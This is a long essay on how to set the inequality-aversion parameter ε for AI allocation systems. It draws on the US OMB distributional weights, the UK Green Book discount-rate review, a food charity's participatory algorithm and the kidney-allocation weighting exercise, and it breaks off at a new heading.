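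Experts who argue about ε do not usually treat survey results as decisive. Pirttilä and Uusitalo note that the economist Partha Dasgupta criticised the Stern Review on climate change for using ε = 1, which he thought unacceptably low. The students' answers in the leaky-bucket experiment implied a value several times lower still. But Dasgupta's objection was about how much the poor should count, so he could accept those answers as accurate data without changing his mind. Philosophers also disagree about what such data can prove. In *Empirical and Armchair Ethics* (2012), Bognar examines an argument against prioritarianism based on surveys about allocating health care, and questions whether the findings support it.

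Several researchers who collect the evidence take a middle position. Gates and colleagues doubt that decision-makers should automatically copy people's intuitive choices, but think it is useful to know them. Cooper and colleagues leave the choice of a final measure to further research and ethical discussion. They add that human rights hold whatever the result of the calculation, and that an AI system that needs their estimates should not operate without human supervision, perhaps ever.

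The middle position is the most convincing, because evidence can narrow the choice of ε without settling it. Since no participant in the health experiment maximised total health, a health authority that sets ε to 0 owes the public a reason. For money, the evidence doesn't support a presumption against 0, because the answers conflict.

Showing people that conflict can still be useful. Under the power mean, anyone whose wage answer implies an ε above 3 should also support a tax of €100 that delivers €1.50 to the poor. Most people would presumably refuse. They would then have to change one of their answers or explain why wages and transfers differ, and a deployer would learn more from the explanation than from either number. Rawls called this process of adjusting principles and judgements to each other reflective equilibrium, and a questionnaire that collects only one answer from each person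 leaves it out.

Measuring a value also does not authorise its use. The 297 people in the life-satisfaction study said what they would prefer in an imaginary society, and nobody asked them to set a rule for real claimants. If they had known that their answers would bind other people, some might have answered differently or wanted to hear from those people first.

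## What happened when governments set such a number?

Unlike survey respondents, a government can make its choice binding on others. The United States and the United Kingdom have both published a value of ε for weighing money, the nearest precedent for a public body setting an AI system's parameter. The American value, 1.4, lasted less than 15 months. The British value was 1.3 when an independent review recommended lowering it to 1.25 in June 2026.

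Both governments use the number, ε, in cost-benefit analysis, where officials add up a policy's gains and losses in money. The standard method counts a dollar the same whoever gains or loses it. Distributional weighting multiplies each gain or loss by a factor that falls as the affected person's income rises, and ε sets how steeply it falls.

### The American weights

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which is part of the president's executive office, tells federal agencies how to analyse their regulations. Its main guidance, Circular A-4, had stood since 2003. In November 2023 OMB issued a new version, under which agencies could multiply the net benefits to any group of people by

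(group's median income / national median income)^(−1.4).

OMB put the formula in a footnote and repeated it in a footnote to Circular A-94, which covers economic policies more generally. Viscusi (2024), in *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not ...*, doubted that many readers could turn the formula into numbers. He did the calculation himself, using a national median of $75,000.

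| Household income | Weight | Benefit needed per $1 of cost | Weighted value of a house worth one year's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 4.66 | $0.22 | $116,400 |
| $50,000 | 1.76 | $0.57 | $88,200 |
| $75,000 | 1.00 | $1.00 | $75,000 |
| $100,000 | 0.67 | $1.50 | $66,800 |
| $200,000 | 0.25 | $3.95 | $50,600 |
| $400,000 | 0.10 | $10.42 | $38,400 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.03 | $37.58 | $27,000 |

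The figures in the third column apply when median households pay for a policy and only households at the income in that row benefit. A policy for households on $25,000 then passes if it delivers 22 cents of unweighted benefit per dollar of cost, while one for households on $1 million has to deliver almost $38.

OMB described 1.4 as the elasticity of marginal utility, the rate at which an extra dollar loses value as income rises. According to Viscusi, the formula also assumes that everyone gets the same utility from the same income and that society's welfare is the sum of those utilities. An agency that used the weights therefore treated well-being as a utilitarian would, with ε = 0, and applied 1.4 only to money. OMB did not claim that the poor deserve extra moral priority, and anyone who believes they do would need a higher figure. Viscusi finds no compelling reason to think that society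 shares any of these assumptions, including the figure of 1.4.

### Why OMB left out risks to life

Analysts put a money value on safety by asking what people would pay for small reductions in risk. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. That sum is the value of a statistical life. Richer people will pay more, so a value that followed income would be higher for their lives, while distributional weights, which count a dollar for less when it goes to someone richer, would lower it. If willingness to pay rose with income exactly as fast as the weights fell, the two would cancel and every life would count the same.

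OMB exempted mortality risks from the weights on the rationale that the weights would completely offset the rise in willingness to pay with income. Viscusi objects that this doesn't fit the evidence. A complete offset requires willingness to pay to have an income elasticity of 1.4. If the true elasticity is 0.6, 10 per cent more income raises willingness to pay by only about 6 per cent. The weights would then overcorrect, and preventing a death in a household on $25,000 would count more than five times as much as preventing one in a household on $200,000, which Viscusi considers unfair. The exemption avoids this result, but only by setting aside the weights where their consequences are hardest to defend.

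It also removed the weights from most of the benefits of federal regulation. Viscusi cites estimates that Environmental Protection Agency rules recently accounted for 80 per cent of the benefits of all federal regulation, and rules on fine particles in the air for about half. In the 2024 revision of the national air quality standards, 99 per cent of the benefits from reducing fine particles came from lower mortality.

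An agency that used the weights on a clean-air rule would therefore have weighted the costs but hardly any of the benefits. If the rule raised electricity bills for households on $50,000, each extra dollar would count as $1.76, while the lives saved in those households would count no more than before. Weights intended to help poorer households could thus count against a rule that protects them.

### The consultation

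OMB published a draft in April 2023 and took comments for 74 days. An outside contractor also chose nine peer reviewers after public nominations. In its *Explanation and Response to Public Input*, OMB (2023) counted 4,498 submissions, named and quoted commenters, and gave reasons for accepting or rejecting their requests. For instance, some commenters wanted every analysis to include a supplement on the regulation's effects on foreigners abroad. OMB refused to require this in every case, because some regulations have so little effect abroad that the analysis would not be worth the effort.

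The document opens with a long list of praise. Christina Romer, one of the peer reviewers, called the guidance "exceptionally well researched and documented". A group that included the economist David Autor, which commented on distributional effects among other subjects, thought the revisions brought the circular closer to modern economics. Another 102 economists said much the same.

The first endorsement on the list comes from Viscusi, who called the draft "very well done" but opposed the distributional weights in the same peer review. Every past president of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis and the two most recent editors-in-chief of its journal wrote jointly to the head of the OMB office in charge of regulation. They supported studying who gains and who loses, but wanted the section on weights removed. OMB acknowledged that experts had raised concerns about particular parts of the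 draft. Its list shows that many economists liked the draft as a whole, which also changed the rules on discounting and on effects abroad, but not how many of them would have supported an ε of 1.4. A public body that wants to know whether people accept its ε has to ask about ε separately.

### Arguments for and against the weights

The best argument for the weights is that leaving them out isn't neutral, since unweighted analysis sets ε to 0 for money. Flood defences for expensive houses then rank above defences for cheap ones almost automatically, because more money is at stake. Viscusi gives an example in which a house worth $400,000 and one worth $50,000 each face a 1 in 100 risk of destruction. By the standard method, protecting the expensive house is worth $4,000 and protecting the cheaper one is worth $500. With the weights, the figures become $384 and $882, so the cheaper house comes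 first.

Viscusi objects to this reversal. He finds it paradoxical that the weighted value of a house falls as its market value rises, as in the last column of the table. But this happens whenever ε is above 1, because a loss of one year's income, multiplied by the weight, is proportional to income^(1 − ε). That quantity is the same for everyone at ε = 1 and falls as income rises when ε is higher. His objection therefore amounts to a claim that losing a year's income is at least as bad for a rich household as for a poor one. Some people will agree, but the opposite view doesn't seem paradoxical.

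His argument about waste is stronger. With the weights, the government could justify spending up to $116,400 to save a house worth $25,000. If it paid the owner $70,700 instead, she would be $45,700 better off after losing the house, and whoever bears the cost would save $45,700. Inflated values could also lead the government to keep protecting homes in places that flood repeatedly, when it would do better to help people move. The arithmetic is right, but the owner benefits only if she is actually paid, and an agency that writes flood standards often has no power to make such payments. When it does have that power, it should include the payment among the options, where it would rank above protecting the house under the same weights.

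Viscusi also compares the weights with the administration's tax policy. President Biden had promised not to raise income taxes on households making less than $400,000 a year, yet under the weights a dollar to a household at that threshold counts for just under a tenth as much as a dollar to a median household. The weights would also justify taking a dollar from a household on $1 million even if only 0.6 cents of it reached a household on $25,000. He suggests that an administration that believed this would want far higher taxes. A president may, however, promise less redistribution than he thinks right in order to win an election. Still, few people would accept losing 99.4 per cent of the money in a transfer if OMB had stated the rule in those terms, and OMB might have learned that by publishing the table along with the exponent.

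His last objection is about who has the right to choose the weights. At a conference in 2023, he said they might reflect the social welfare function of Biden's OMB, but not society's. He predicted that any Republican or centrist Democratic administration would remove them.

### Withdrawal in 2025

On 31 January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, which directed OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 version. The order appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, in February, which may be why some accounts date the withdrawal to that month.

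Viscusi's prediction about a Republican administration had come true, but that is weak evidence that he was right about society's values. The order withdrew the whole circular, so it doesn't show that the administration objected to 1.4 in particular. An election also decides many questions at once, and few voters can have had a view on that number.

The episode shows that the number had little protection. One president instructed OMB to revise the circular, in a memorandum of January 2021 and an executive order of April 2023, and another president's order undid the revision. Congress voted on neither the value nor its removal. The consultation gave OMB better reasons and a public record of them, but it gave nobody outside the executive branch a stake in keeping the result.

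### Two British numbers

The Green Book is the British Treasury's guidance on assessing proposals for public spending and regulation. Departments must follow it for any proposal that involves significant public money (HM Treasury, *The Green Book*, 2013). Before the 2026 review, it set the inequality-aversion parameter at 1.3 for weighting money between richer and poorer people alive today, and at 1.0 for comparing people today with people in the future.

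The comparison over time works through the discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit loses value for each year of delay. In guidance from February 2026, HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, the rate for short-term proposals was 3.5 per cent after inflation. The Treasury reached it by adding three parts:

- 0.5 per cent for a general preference for benefits that come sooner;
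- 2 per cent for growth, which is the elasticity of marginal utility (1.0) multiplied by expected annual growth in consumption per person (2 per cent);
- 1 per cent for the risk of catastrophe.

The elasticity belongs in this sum because people in the future will probably be richer, so an extra pound should do less for them. If consumption grows by 1.5 per cent a year, the average person will be about 2.1 times as rich in 50 years. For this reason alone, a pound for that person counts as about 48p today at an elasticity of 1, and 39p at 1.25. A higher elasticity therefore favours the poor over the rich today, and also favours people today over later generations. Someone who wants both a strong preference for the worst off and a low discount rate has to deny that people will be richer in the future, or use two different elasticities.

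### How the review arrived at 1.25

In January 2025 Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, promised to examine whether the Green Book treated investment outside London and the south-east fairly. That led to a separate inquiry into the discount rate, and in December 2025 the government appointed Mark Freeman of the University of York and Ben Groom of the University of Exeter to carry it out. HM Treasury's published terms of reference gave them full authority over the contents of their report but let the Treasury decide whether to accept it.

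For *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) gathered opinions as well as evidence. They opened an online survey on 19 January, shared it on social media, sent it to professional societies and wrote to 70 contacts at British universities. Anyone could answer, but they aimed it mainly at academics because the Treasury had asked them to reflect the range of academic views. They also held panels with experts and met officials from public bodies that use the discount rate.

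Respondents thought that an elasticity of 1.0 was too low. A majority agreed that the discount rate should come from an account of social welfare and not simply from the returns available to private investors, and a strong majority wanted regional objectives handled through weights on people's gains and losses. Freeman and Groom followed them on all three points. Many respondents also wanted riskier projects to have their own discount rates, but Freeman and Groom declined because they thought the evidence was too thin and the adjustment too burdensome for most projects. It seems right that the survey informed the result without deciding it, since the respondents were a self-selected group of mostly academics who could claim expertise but had no mandate to decide.

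Based on the evidence, Freeman and Groom put the plausible range for both the elasticity and ε at 1 to 1.5 and recommended the midpoint, 1.25, for each. They had empirical reasons to raise the elasticity from 1.0, which was at the bottom of the range. They recommended lowering ε from 1.3 because the two parameters are conceptually similar and they thought a single value would be simpler. None of the evidence they report counts against 1.3 itself.

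The table applies the values in question to people at different incomes.

| Income relative to the median | ε = 1 | ε = 1.25 | ε = 1.3 | ε = 1.4 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 3.00 | 3.95 | 4.17 | 4.66 | 5.20 |
| One half | 2.00 | 2.38 | 2.46 | 2.64 | 2.83 |
| Twice | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Ten times | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Lowering the parameter from 1.3 to 1.25 makes little difference. A scheme that costs median taxpayers £1 million and benefits only people on a third of the median income needs benefits of about £240,000 to pass at 1.3 and about £253,000 at 1.25. Moving from 1 to 1.5 makes much more difference, cutting the required benefits from £333,000 to £192,000.

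Freeman and Groom say that "welfare" has several meanings, each of which suggests a different way to estimate the parameters, and they call their version of the formula a pragmatic simplification. They think a present value should express the Treasury's "single best view of what constitutes social welfare". On that view, 1.25 is an official valuation rather than a discovered fact, and the government must take responsibility for it even though evidence can inform it.

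Freeman and Groom want the Treasury to publish one discount rate for each combination of risk and time span, and to stop asking departments to test projects at alternative rates. A single rate prevents a department from picking whichever one makes its project look best. But a reader who sees only one result can't tell whether it would hold at another plausible rate. Freeman and Groom partly address this by asking departments to report the undiscounted benefits of very long projects year by year, so that people can discuss fairness between generations separately.

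### Weights for places

The review's advice on regions raises a problem that the American formula shares. Freeman and Groom recommend that the Treasury reflect regional objectives in the weights on costs and benefits rather than in the discount rate. They also want it to reconsider how it constructs those weights and whether they should change over time.

A single weight for a whole place can be wrong for people in it. Take three households with incomes of $25,000, $75,000 and $200,000. Their median income is $75,000, so the American formula gives the group a weight of 1, and a benefit of $100 to each household counts as $300 in total. If each household had its own weight, the same benefits would count as $591, with $466 of that from the poorest household. A group weight based on the median does not reflect inequality within the group. A poor household in a rich district fares worst, because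 its benefits get the low weight set by its neighbours' incomes. Anyone who sets ε should say whether it applies to individuals, households or places, since that choice can matter more than whether ε is 1.25 or 1.4.

### What the Treasury accepted

EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026) reported that the Treasury published a 19-page response on 28 October 2026. The Treasury updated the Green Book the same day. According to the University of York (2026), the government cut the headline discount rate from 3.5 to 3 per cent. Freeman and Groom had recommended the 3 per cent rate.

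The new rate alone doesn't show which ε the Treasury prefers. With an ε of 1.25, growth of 1.5 per cent and a deduction of 0.5 per cent for the chance of rare disasters, Freeman and Groom's formula gives 1.875 per cent. They rounded this up to 2 per cent after comparing it with government bond yields, their survey and other countries' practice, and added 1 per cent for the risk of a typical project. An ε of 1 would have given 1.5 per cent and an ε of 1.5 would have given 2.25 per cent, and a government could have started from any of these and still settled on 2. The weights between rich and poor depend only on ε, so no other input can offset the choice of ε there.

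The wider reform outlasted a change of leadership. Andy Burnham's government kept Reeves's aim of changing the Green Book to help overlooked regions, and it announced new guidance for judging several investments in one area together in *PM puts communities first in government investment rules shake up*. This is weak evidence that the British approach is more durable than the American one, because Reeves and Burnham belong to the same party and no government that dislikes the number's effects has yet taken office.

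### What carries over to AI

A body that sets ε for an AI system could copy several practices from these cases. It should publish the weights that ε produces at real incomes, since Viscusi's table prompted questions that the exponent in a footnote would not have. It should answer objections in writing and by name, as OMB did. It should also set a date to review the value. Freeman and Groom want the Treasury to review the discount rate at least every five years, and sooner if growth forecasts change substantially. Such reviews would give opponents of a value a regular chance to argue against it.

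Optional use is harder to recommend. OMB let agencies choose whether to apply the weights, which lets them use their knowledge of particular cases. But suppose an agency has two policies that median-income households would pay for. The first delivers 80 cents of benefit per dollar of cost to households on $50,000, and passes only with weights, which raise its ratio to 1.41. The second delivers $1.20 per dollar to households on $100,000, and weights would make it fail by lowering its ratio to 0.80. An agency that can decide case by case can approve both. A deployer of an AI system should be able to opt out of a recommended ε only in advance and for a whole programme, or should have to publish the results with and without it.

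When a successor reverses the policy, that is partly a sign that accountability works, since people who disliked the American weights could vote for a party likely to remove them. But while an agency analyst can stop using a formula the day OMB withdraws it, an AI model trained in 2024 with ε = 1.4 would keep using that value after January 2025 until somebody retrained or replaced it. A government that may change its mind therefore needs a system that accepts ε as an input, or a portfolio of policies that already includes one for the new value.

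Frequent changes can also be unfair to the people affected. Two households with the same needs could have received different treatment because one applied for a flat in December 2024 and the other in February 2025.

### What does not carry over

Both governments chose their numbers for money and hesitated to extend them to health. OMB exempted deaths, and the Green Book had a separate discount rate of 1.5 per cent for health because the Treasury accepted the argument that health doesn't lose value the way money does as people grow richer. Freeman and Groom now recommend a single rate for everything, but only after departments have given health a monetary value, which may rise over time. Neither government supports a hospital applying 1.25 directly to years of life or chances of survival.

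The weights also behave differently from a power mean, even at the same ε. An appraisal usually fixes each person's weight at her current income, while an AI system that maximises a power mean accounts for how the weights change as it moves money. Suppose a department considers moving three people from policy A (incomes of 9, 9 and 3) to policy B (6 each). At ε = 1.25, the person on 3 has 3.95 times the weight of each of the others, so her gain of 3 counts as 11.8 and outweighs their combined loss of 6. Fixed weights also favour the move at 1.3 and 1.4. But if the three already live under B, their weights are equal, and fixed weights favour moving back to A, because two people gain 6 in total and one loses 3.

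With a power mean, the choice between A and B doesn't depend on where people start, but it switches at ε = 1.28, which lies between the Green Book's 1.3 and the review's 1.25. If the Green Book adopted the review's figure, an AI system that copied its ε from the Green Book would switch from B to A, and the person at the bottom would fall from 6 to 3. This would happen because two economists thought one number was simpler than two. Their recommendation is sensible for marginal public projects, but nobody tested it for use in AI systems.

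An appraisal is also only advice to ministers, who can approve a scheme that scores badly or reject one that scores well. HM Treasury says that the Green Book doesn't set objectives or determine policy decisions. When an AI system allocates money or flats directly, ε determines the outcome unless a person intervenes, in thousands of cases that no minister will read. An error of 0.1 in ε is more serious in such a system and harder to notice.

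Finally, a developer that copies a government's number does not gain the government's authority to set it. The Treasury may set ε for British public spending because it belongs to a government that Parliament can question and voters can remove. If a company builds 1.25 into a benefits system for Ohio, it has a respectable source for the figure, but Ohio's claimants have no more control over the choice than if the company had invented it.

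## Can the people affected by an allocation set it?

Ohio's claimants would have some control over ε if the people running the benefits system asked them to help set it. A food charity in Pittsburgh and the US organ-transplant network have both asked people involved in an allocation how to weigh competing goals. At the charity, researchers built a computer model of each participant and had the models vote on donations. The transplant network treated its participants' answers as advice.

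### A model of each person

412 Food Rescue is a non-profit whose volunteers collect donated food and drive it to recipient organisations, such as shelters and food pantries. An employee, the dispatcher, decides where each donation goes. Sending food to the neediest places can mean longer drives, and the staff were unsure how to balance need against distance. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year-long project in which staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations designed an algorithm to recommend recipients.

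Twenty-three people contributed a model. Fifteen of them completed the whole process: three employees, two donors, five volunteers and five people from recipient organisations. It had four steps:

1. Each person saw 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipient organisations and chose which should get a donation. The descriptions covered travel time, the number of clients, the type of food, recent donations, and the income, poverty and access to food in the clients' neighbourhood.
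2. Software estimated how much weight the person gave to each factor. An organisation's score was the weighted sum of its factors, and the software allowed for wavering when two scores were close.
3. The person also wrote a scoring rule by hand, giving points for each factor.
4. The researchers tested both models on 50 new pairs, showed the person where they went wrong, and asked which one represented her beliefs better.

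Ten people preferred the model learned from their choices, and five preferred the rule they had written themselves. Among the 14 people with full test results, the learned models predicted 83 per cent of choices on average and the handwritten rules 78 per cent. One man kept his handwritten rule although it predicted 76 per cent of his choices and the learned model predicted 90 per cent. He thought that policy should come from principles, not from reactions to individual cases.

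For each donation, every model ranks all the eligible organisations, and the algorithm combines the rankings by Borda count. All but one participant thought the weight of a group's vote should depend on its role. On average, participants gave the staff 46 per cent of the vote, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. Three employees shared the staff's 46 per cent, so each had more voting power than all the donors together. The donors agreed that they should have the least, since they have no further role after handing over the food.

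The software shows the dispatcher the 12 highest-scoring organisations and how each group ranked them, and the dispatcher makes the final decision. Nearly all the participants approved, because a dispatcher may know things the algorithm doesn't, such as which organisation likes to bake peach pies.

### What the vote changed

Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared its choices with those the dispatchers had made.

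| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations (0 is most equal, 100 least) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the least-served half of organisations | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread donations more evenly than the dispatchers had, sent more to poor areas and shortened the drives. But the dispatchers had not meant to be so uneven. Lee and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to dispatchers tending to think of organisations they had served recently. Choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, so donations can be spread evenly without anybody's participation, although random choice would not have favoured poorer areas as the algorithm did. The test shows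 that a consistent rule can outperform busy dispatchers. The researchers didn't compare the algorithm with one that they or the staff had designed alone, so the test doesn't establish how much the vote contributed.

The result also came from a simulation in which no organisation could turn food down. It measures equality between organisations rather than between their clients, although one organisation may serve a handful of people a month and another may serve 1,000.

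Every participant said that including several groups made the algorithm and the charity seem fairer. Staff learned that they disagreed about whether to favour large or mid-sized organisations, and that volunteers minded long drives less than staff had assumed. One volunteer trusted the charity less afterward because its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, which mattered most to her.

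Her concern still applies to the software that came later. Food Rescue Hero, the platform that 412 Food Rescue uses, began work on a tool called Suggested Nonprofits with Min Kyung Lee, the lead author of the 2019 paper. According to Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution*, the tool screens out organisations that are closed or can't take the food, then moves up those that are nearby or haven't had a donation for a while. It doesn't yet use data on food insecurity, because coverage is patchy. In 2019, the staff had given by far the most weight to travel time and the date of the last donation. The description doesn't mention a vote or the participants' models, and dispatchers still decide.

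### Reporting how much you mind inequality

The food charity's participants judged recipients one pair at a time. *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation* (Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe, 2024) instead proposes a method that lets people say how much they care about inequality in the whole allocation. The study is mathematical and had no participants.

In the standard approach, people report how much they value the items on offer, and the designer maximises the sum of their utilities. In the participatory version, each person also reports two numbers. One, a, is how much she minds others being ahead of her, and the other, b, is how much she minds being ahead of them. The designer then replaces her utility with

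utility − a × (average amount by which others are ahead of her) − b × (average amount by which she is ahead of others)

and maximises the sum of these adjusted utilities. When taking the averages, someone who isn't ahead counts as zero. Shirali and colleagues assume that a is at least as large as b and that both are below 0.5.

Suppose the three people choosing between policy A (9, 9 and 3) and policy B (6 each) all report 0.3 for both a and b. Under A, the person on 3 is 6 behind each of the others, which subtracts 1.8 from the total. Each person on 9 is ahead of the others by 3 on average, which subtracts 0.9. The adjusted total is 21 − 1.8 − 0.9 − 0.9 = 17.4. B has no gaps, so its total stays at 18, which is higher. If everyone reports the same a and b, B has the higher total whenever a + b is more than 0.5.

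Shirali and colleagues measure three effects of asking people. The loss is the fall in ordinary total utility, which is 3 in this example. The gain is the rise in the adjusted total, which is 0.6. The individual trade-off is the largest ratio, for any one person, of what she would have had under the standard approach to what she gets now. That ratio is 9/6, or 1.5.

The loss, as a share of the total, provably grows at most in proportion to how averse people are to inequality, however many people take part. If people's tastes for the items are independent draws from the same distribution, the limit is tighter and grows with the square of their aversion, so halving the aversion cuts the limit to a quarter. In some cases the gain can be arbitrarily large compared with the loss. For individuals, however, the worst trade-off can grow in proportion to the number of participants, so one person can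 suffer a ruinous loss even when the average loss is small.

People can also gain by lying. If all three really have a and b of 0.1, the adjusted total for A is 19.8, so A wins. But if the person on 3 reports an a of 0.45, A's total falls to 17.7, B wins, and her income doubles. The two at the top can undo this by reporting a b close to zero, which raises A's total to about 18.3. The reports would then show who stands to gain and very little about what anyone believes. Shirali and colleagues discuss ways to elicit honest answers, but a public body couldn't assume honest answers when people know their own positions.

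Even honest reports can work against the worst off. If the person on 3 has got used to having less and reports an a near zero, B can win only when both others report almost the highest b the model allows. Her resignation would then count as a reason to leave her on 3. The designer still chooses which concerns people may report and adds up the adjusted utilities with equal weight.

### Weighing goals for donated kidneys

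The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for who is offered a kidney from a deceased donor in the United States. In 2022 these rules sorted candidates into classes, and nobody in a lower class could rank above anyone in a higher one. OPTN planned to replace the classes with a single score for each candidate, an approach called continuous distribution. Weimer, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, lists its five goals: saving the sickest candidates, improving long-term survival, providing opportunities for people who are hard to match, providing opportunities for groups such as children and former living donors, and placing kidneys efficiently.

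From January to March 2022, OPTN ran an online exercise to learn how people weighed the considerations behind these goals. Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*, reports that 431 people took part. About 65 per cent were transplant-hospital professionals, 10 per cent were in the patient category, and 1 per cent were members of the general public or others. Most people in the patient category already had a transplant or were related to someone who did, so those who registered as patients still waiting were at most about 5 per cent of participants.

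Participants compared eight kinds of candidate in 28 pairs, assuming that the two candidates in each pair were otherwise identical. They rated the strength of each preference from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely important). A method called the analytic hierarchy process converts such ratings into weights. For example, suppose someone rates urgency as three times as important as waiting time and six times as important as living nearby, and waiting time as twice as important as living nearby. The weights are then in the ratio 6 : 2 : 1, or about 67, 22 and 11 per cent.

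The overall preferences in the 28 comparisons form a consistent order:

1. someone who urgently needs a kidney because dialysis is no longer possible
2. someone who is extremely hard to match
3. children and former living donors, between whom opinion was split
4. someone likely to live a long time with a well-matched kidney
5. someone who has waited 10 to 15 years
6. someone who has had a liver transplant and now needs a kidney
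7. someone who lives near the donor's hospital

Participants gave several groups priority over the candidate likely to live longest with the kidney. A rule that only maximised years of life would be unlikely to do this. But OPTN told participants to ignore how often each situation arises, so their answers don't show how many years of life they would give up in total.

Because hospital professionals dominated the raw results, Larkin also gives a version in which all six groups count equally, so each of the few participants from the general public counts dozens of times as much as each hospital professional. In April she reported "variability in the weights between the different demographic groups". In August, Larkin and White (2022), in *Update on Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata*, described the weights from the same exercise as generally consistent across groups. OPTN's staff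 judged, on the participants' behalf, how much disagreement counts as consistency.

### What became of the weights

The kidney and pancreas committees never promised to adopt the results. Larkin and White explain that the exercise was "not being rigidly used to prescribe weights" and that the committees also had to follow federal law. The answers served as a starting point for choosing weights to simulate. In October 2022, Weaver, Miller and colleagues reported simulations of four scenarios, each with different weights, alongside the existing policy.

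Better software then gave the committees far more policies to choose from. In *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025) cut the time to simulate a year of allocation from more than six hours to about 15 seconds. They simulated 50,000 policies and highlighted four that balanced the goals differently. Committee members could explore the results on an interactive website and see how each set of weights would affect patients, which the 431 participants could not do when they gave their answers.

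In July 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, halted all new work on continuous distribution. According to HRSA's *Modernization in Action* (2025), OPTN first had to deal with allocation out of sequence, in which an organ goes to someone other than the next candidate in the official order. In March 2026 the group working on this problem was still moving from assessment to planning (OPTN, 2026). Four years after the exercise closed, OPTN had not used the resulting weights to allocate kidneys, for a reason unrelated to what participants said.

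Patients have also complained of being ignored in lung allocation. In a February 2026 letter, patient groups including the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) objected that unanimous recommendations from OPTN's Lung Committee, which includes community representatives, appeared to have been overridden. They asked how expert advice and clinical evidence had informed the decision.

### Who writes the questions

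Critics of participation point out that the designer makes many decisions before participants answer any questions. In the kidney exercise, participants weighed the attributes against one another, but the committees decided how to convert each attribute into points. For waiting time, they chose a straight line with full points at 10 years and no cap, so a candidate who has waited 5 years gets half the full points and one who has waited 15 years gets one and a half times the full points. If they had chosen a curve that rose slowly at first, the candidate at 5 years might get only a tenth, and the ranking could change even though the participants' weights stayed the same.

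The form of a question can also change the answer. One of the charity's employees thought about daily operations and stressed travel time when she compared pairs of organisations, but favoured poorer areas when she wrote a scoring rule. She chose the model based on her comparisons as more realistic, but described the scoring rule as a way to push herself beyond operational thinking. It isn't obvious which model reflects her real view, and a researcher who had used only one method would not have noticed the difference.

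Lee and colleagues reply that they based the factors on interviews with participants, and they plan to let people comment online on the factors, the groups included and the measures of success. Showing each person two models and the mistakes each one made also let her correct the researchers' picture of her. These are good safeguards, but they take hours of work with each person, which would be hard to do for a whole country.

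### Can a minority make a difference?

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, study a common way of combining participants' views. Each person has a list of weights on the features of a case, and the system uses the average of these lists. To keep the mathematics simple, they assume that there are two groups, that everyone within a group agrees, and that all kinds of case are equally common.

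Even if everyone is honest, averaging lets a minority win less than its share of disputes, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more often. By their formula, a minority of 20 per cent that disagrees with the majority in half of all cases gets its way in about 16 per cent of the disputed ones. If the groups disagree in five cases out of six, that falls to 6 per cent.

The majority can do better still by exaggerating. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average match its own true preferences exactly. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute in any stable outcome, meaning one in which neither group could gain by changing its report alone, though such an outcome does not always exist.

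The food charity's algorithm combined rankings instead of averaging weights, so these results don't apply to it directly, but Feffer and colleagues warn that Borda count isn't necessarily safe from strategic voting. Lee and colleagues think cheating is virtually impossible in their system because each model votes on many unpredictable donations. That seems too confident, because a recipient organisation's size and its neighbourhood's poverty rate change little between donations, so its representative can predict that more weight on those features will help. A single representative had less than 5 per cent of the vote, which limits the damage, but several similar organisations could act together.

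Feffer and colleagues conclude that designers should give disadvantaged communities an effective voice and help people deliberate, rather than just putting their disagreements through a formula. Deliberation could help when people misunderstand one another, as the charity's staff had misjudged its volunteers. But when people's interests conflict, someone still has to decide how much to protect the minority.

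### Token participation and absent groups

Taking part can be demanding and still change very little. Lee and colleagues paid participants $10 an hour for sessions totaling at least four hours, and eight of the 23 stopped after the first stage. The kidney exercise had no effect on allocation in the following four years.

Limiting participants to an advisory role is defensible when they don't represent the people affected. It would have been wrong to bind every kidney patient to the answers of 431 volunteers, two thirds of whom worked in transplant hospitals. But a body that asks for advice should say beforehand who will decide, and explain afterwards where it didn't follow that advice. Lee and colleagues suggest giving participants direct control where their trust and motivation matter most, or where a community already governs itself.

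The people who eat the donated food had no model in the charity's vote. Recipient organisations often have no reliable way to contact their clients, some of whom lack regular email or telephone access. Staff at a food pantry may know what their clients need, but they also want food for their own pantry, and nobody represents the people whom no organisation serves. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the gap and propose targeted recruitment and an educational programme for clients. Until clients take part, the project shows that a charity can share power with its partners, but it has a much weaker claim to represent the people with most at stake.

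Those who take part often have a personal stake. In the kidney exercise, one participant argued for hard-to-match candidates and mentioned being one, and a living donor defended the priority that donors had been promised. Such people know things that a committee might miss, so recruiting people with opposing interests, or [choosing participants at random](#), is a better safeguard than excluding them.

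### A ranking or a value of ε?

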